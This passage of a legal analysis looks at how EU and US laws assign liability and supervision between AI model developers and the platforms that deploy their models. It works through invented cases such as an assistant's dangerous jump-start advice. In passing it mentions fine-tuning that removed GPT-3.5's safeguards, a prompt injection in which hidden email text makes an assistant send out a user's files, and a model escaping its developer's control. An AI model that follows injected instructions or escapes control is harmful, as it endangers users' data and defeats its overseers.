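The European Commission (2025) acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet this test. Computing power is a poor measure of danger. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A system prompt requires no training, yet Neumann and colleagues found that it can noticeably change what a model writes. The one-third rule is only indicative, so a regulator could still argue that a change that used less computing power significantly increased the systemic risk. The guidelines aren't legally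 binding either, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

A developer can also avoid the provider's duties by clearly ruling out use of its model in the EU. If a platform still puts the model into a product and sells that product there, the Commission treats the platform as the model's provider.

### High-risk products

The AI Act's strictest rules for products apply to high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or grading students. Ordinary chat assistants generally aren't high-risk. Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market. A payroll company would do this by selling another firm's hiring software under its own brand. The two companies may agree to divide the work differently, but it is unclear how far that would protect the payroll company from a regulator.

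A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool that filters job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model. It is less clear what happens if an employer gives everyone a general assistant and the personnel department starts using it to compare candidates. In that case the duties might fall on Microsoft's customer rather than on Microsoft or OpenAI. (Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared.)

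It is also unclear when an update counts as a substantial modification. Replacing the model inside a hiring tool with a newer one may count, unless the vendor planned for such changes in its original assessment. Schnurr also describes a hospital in which one system rates patients' risk before surgery and passes the rating to systems that advise on anesthesia and watch for complications. The first system's maker recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the other systems now receive ratings on a different scale from the one their makers tested, and one of them may start to miss patients in danger, even though possibly nobody has made a substantial modification. Reed and colleagues note that such risks may become apparent only once somebody uses the combined systems.

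The 2026 amendments strengthen companies' duty to help each other. If another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, the original provider must share documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with that system's provider on what information and help the supplier will give. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These duties don't apply before December 2027.

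The ban on nonconsensual sexual images already applies. A company may not put an AI system on the market that is designed to make such images, or one that can foreseeably produce them without much technical effort and lacks adequate safeguards. Because the ban applies to AI systems, a company that builds an image app on Grok needs to check its own app and can't simply rely on xAI's filters. It is less certain that the ban covers an app store, since "placing on the market" means making a product available for the first time, which the app's developer normally does.

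### Who hears about a serious incident

When the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, Article 73 will require the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and serious damage to property. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. A business that uses the system must tell the provider first. The Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

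Article 55 already requires providers of models with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay." A voluntary code of practice for developers adds deadlines similar to those in Article 73.

This leaves a gap in incident reporting for ordinary assistants. Suppose ChatGPT, through Siri, gives advice that seriously injures a user. OpenAI probably has to report the incident if it finds out, but the user may complain only to Apple. Siri isn't a high-risk system in this use, so Article 73 doesn't require Apple to report the incident, and neither article requires it to tell OpenAI. Under the code of practice, developers should make it easy for other companies to report incidents to them, but the code doesn't require Apple to report anything to OpenAI.

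### Two supervisors for one product

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under the 2026 amendments, it alone also supervises most products built on a model from the same company or corporate group. If the model comes from an unrelated company, national authorities generally supervise the product.

The AI Office would therefore supervise the OpenAI or Anthropic model behind Copilot in Word, while a national authority would supervise Microsoft's product. If Microsoft used one of its own image models for some pictures and OpenAI's for others, the authority responsible for the product might depend on which model made the picture. The Commission has designated Bing as a very large search engine, and the AI Office supervises AI features built into such services, whoever made the model.

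This division could make it harder to find the cause of a fault. A national authority might have Microsoft's system prompt but not OpenAI's training records, while the AI Office might have the records but not the prompt. But the law requires the authorities to cooperate. A national authority that suspects a violation in a product under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to act, and the office must reply within four months. Separate European Union rules on model evaluations let the Commission request the same levels of access as the provider's employees have, and require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do.

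The AI Act lets authorities fine a company or take its product off the market, but an injured person who wants compensation has to seek it under a different law.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It also covers AI systems and connected digital components, according to the law firm Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Inside Privacy notes that people can claim for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount. The directive generally doesn't cover a purely financial loss, such as one caused by a missed tax deadline.

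The directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, but each member state has to write it into national law. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, and the three furthest along, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands, aimed to adopt theirs that fall. Seven more had taken first steps, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a company. A court there would apply the older national rules and interpret them in line with the directive as far as it could.

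National laws will also differ on some points, including the development-risk defense, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An AI company might use this defense for a fault that no known test would have revealed. Germany plans to keep the defense for most products, but Finland excludes it. Finland and Sweden may also make it easier for injured people to get help proving a technically complicated case.

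These are the articles that matter most when two companies contributed to a product:

| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 4 | An intangible item, such as a model, can be a component; a manufacturer "controls" an update if it supplies it or consents to it |
| 8 | The manufacturers of the product and of a defective component can both be liable |
| 11 | A manufacturer can't escape liability for a faulty update under its control by showing that the product was safe when sold |
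| 12 | An injured person can claim the full amount from any one of the liable companies |
| 14 | A company that has paid can seek a contribution from the others |
| 15 | A contract can't limit what the injured person can claim under the directive |

### A car battery explodes

In this invented case, a driver in the Netherlands buys a phone in the spring of 2027, when Dutch law already matches the directive. The phone has a built-in assistant that carries the platform's name but runs on another company's model. At first, the assistant correctly tells people jump-starting a car to attach the last clamp to bare metal, away from the dead battery. In the summer, the platform installs an updated model from the developer, and the assistant starts telling people to attach it to the battery itself. The driver follows this advice, a spark ignites gas from the battery, and the explosion damages one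 of the driver's eyes. A court values the harm at €90,000.

The driver can sue the platform as the manufacturer because the phone and the assistant carry its name. The platform can't defend itself by showing that the phone gave good advice when it left the factory. The driver can also sue the developer because the model is a component the platform chose to integrate. If the developer pushed the update without asking the platform, the driver would argue that the platform had consented to such updates in the contract. That argument is plausible, but courts haven't tested it for language models.

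If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the driver can also sue the phone's importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. The shop that sold the phone is normally liable only if it can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the driver's request.

The developer may have a defense, because a component maker isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. If the model would have answered correctly without the instruction in the platform's system prompt to leave out safety details, the developer could blame the platform. Both could be liable if the update had made the model worse at following such instructions safely.

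The driver still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury. Under Article 9, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible. If the company refuses, Article 10 lets the court presume that the product was defective. But a company has to disclose only the evidence it has, and that may not include the conversation. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, which may help the driver when the case depends on how a model works.

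A larger uncertainty is whether bad advice counts as a defect. According to the directive's introductory text, information isn't a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper wasn't a defective product just because a column in it recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The platform would probably cite this ruling. The driver could reply that the assistant is software, which the new directive expressly covers, and that it malfunctioned by producing dangerous instructions. The driver's reading seems better, since otherwise the directive would do little for people harmed by a chatbot, but the court hasn't decided the question.

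Suppose the driver wins and collects the full €90,000 from the platform. The platform can then seek a contribution from the developer under national law and their contract. If a court puts 70% of the responsibility on the developer, the result depends on what the two companies agreed:

| What the companies agreed | Developer repays | Platform bears |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about such losses | €63,000 | €27,000 |
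| A €20,000 cap on the developer's liability | €20,000 | €70,000 |
| An indemnity from the developer for all harm from its model | €90,000 | €0 |
| The developer was a small company, and the platform waived its claim | €0 | €90,000 |

Article 12 expressly recognizes waivers like the one in the last row, but only for developers that were small or very small companies when they released the software. This protects start-ups from being ruined by a large customer's claim. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are too big to qualify.

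The driver could instead collect the €90,000 from the developer, which couldn't use the €20,000 cap against the driver. The developer could then seek €27,000 from the platform, leaving it €43,000 above its cap. Its right to recover that €43,000 would depend on whether the contract only limits the platform's claims or also requires the platform to reimburse the developer for anything above the cap. A developer that wants the same protection whichever company the driver collects from has to ask for both clauses.

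Timing could also cause disputes, because two identical phones may fall under different rules if the manufacturer put one on the EU market in November 2026 and the other in late December. The directive's introductory text suggests that a product counts as newly on the market when a software update substantially modifies it. Replacing the model in an old phone's assistant might therefore bring the phone under the new rules, but it isn't clear how large the change would have to be.

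### Security flaws in a supplier's component

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. From December 11, 2027, Article 13 will require manufacturers to check that components from other companies don't make their products insecure. If a manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell whoever makes or maintains it and deal with the problem in its own product. Neither Apple nor Microsoft is publicly known to have accepted a duty to notify a partner in the same way about harmful answers.

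Reporting duties started earlier, on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents.

The Cyber Resilience Act would fit a case like Lenovo's adware well, because the program exposed encrypted traffic to attackers. It would also cover some flaws in AI assistants. For example, if hidden text in an email could make an assistant send a user's files to a stranger, the manufacturer would have to treat that as a security flaw. Wrong advice about a car battery isn't a security flaw, even if it's dangerous, and neither is a sexualized picture that an image generator produces from a harmless request. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act confirm that high-risk systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's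 security requirements also satisfy those of the AI Act, but they don't extend the Cyber Resilience Act to harmful content.

The law is less clear about a model that runs on the developer's servers. A product includes remote processing if the manufacturer designed that processing or had it designed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A platform's own server model probably meets that test if the assistant can't answer without it. ChatGPT in Siri is harder to classify, because OpenAI designed it for its own customers and Siri works without it.

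### California, New York and Illinois

The main US state laws focus on catastrophic risks and on the companies that train the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers," which train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

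New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also covers large frontier developers. It is the first state law to require them to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

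California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours. Both states' laws cover much rarer incidents than the EU's rules do. California's definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means a single event involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also includes cases where a model escapes its developer's control and injures someone. An assistant's bad advice about a car battery would almost certainly not qualify.

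A platform that only adds a system prompt or filters to another company's model isn't a frontier developer under California's SB 53. Further training usually won't make it one either, because the company must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The platform in the example, which used 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to adapt a model, could be a provider under the EU's guidelines, but it would be at only 5% of California's threshold. A platform may still be covered because of other models it trains.

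California's approach has some merit because the company that trains a model is usually best able to assess whether it could help someone build a weapon. The approach works less well for harm that comes from combining a model with a product. If a platform removes a filter or gives an assistant access to dangerous tools, the developer may not know, and SB 53 doesn't require the platform to report what happens.

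Another California law, AB 316, does apply to platforms. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A platform can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the developer was partly to blame. The law doesn't settle how the companies should divide the loss.

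The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. A company that deploys someone else's system could be held liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system. The bill would also restrict contracts that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. It remains a proposal, so Americans still depend mostly on state law and on how judges apply older product liability rules.

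### Applying the rules to Apple

Under the AI Act, OpenAI is clearly the provider of the model behind ChatGPT in Siri. It also seems to be the provider of ChatGPT as a product, in which case the AI Office would supervise both the model and the product. Apple's role is less certain. If Siri only passes questions to ChatGPT, Apple may not count as a downstream provider and may have no right to the model's documentation. If a regulator decides that Apple has integrated OpenAI's model into Siri, Apple gets that right but also takes on more responsibility for the result.

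Apple could more easily be liable under the Product Liability Directive, because a component can be something merely "inter-connected" with a product. A user harmed by ChatGPT's answer could argue that Apple connected ChatGPT to the iPhone and presented the answer in Siri. Apple could again reply that it had clearly named another company's service, but this doesn't automatically protect it.

It is unclear whether Google's contribution to Apple's own models makes Google a provider too. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company is a model's provider if it has another firm develop the model on its behalf and then markets it. Apple gives the models its own name and lets app developers use one of them, so it probably meets this test. But under the same guidelines, a company that develops a model and supplies it to another firm in the EU is normally the provider. If Google delivered a custom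 version of Gemini for Apple to finish, each company could cite one of these examples to argue that the other is the provider.

Even Apple's smallest language model probably counts as general-purpose, since it has 3 billion parameters and the European Commission associates its threshold with about 1 billion. It is much harder to tell whether any of Apple's models has systemic risk, because that depends on how Apple trained them, and Apple hasn't published enough about its training. If Apple trained new models on Gemini's answers, each would have to meet the criteria for systemic risk on its own. If Apple started with a version of Gemini that has systemic risk and modified it enough to become the provider of the modified model, the Commission would presume that Apple's version also has systemic risk.

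The answer also affects who supervises Siri AI, which Apple said it would offer in the EU on Macs and the Vision Pro. If Apple is the provider of both the models and Siri, the AI Office supervises both. If Google is the provider of Cloud Pro, the largest model, national authorities might supervise Siri when it uses that model.

An injured user in the EU could sue Apple as the manufacturer in either case. Suing Google would raise the question of whether Google had supplied a component at all, as it would in the United States.

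California's SB 53 applies to Apple only if Apple has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model. Apple hasn't disclosed whether it meets this threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have fit Apple's situation better, because it covered models that a company distilled from a frontier model using more than $5 million of computing. New York later amended the law to follow California's more closely.
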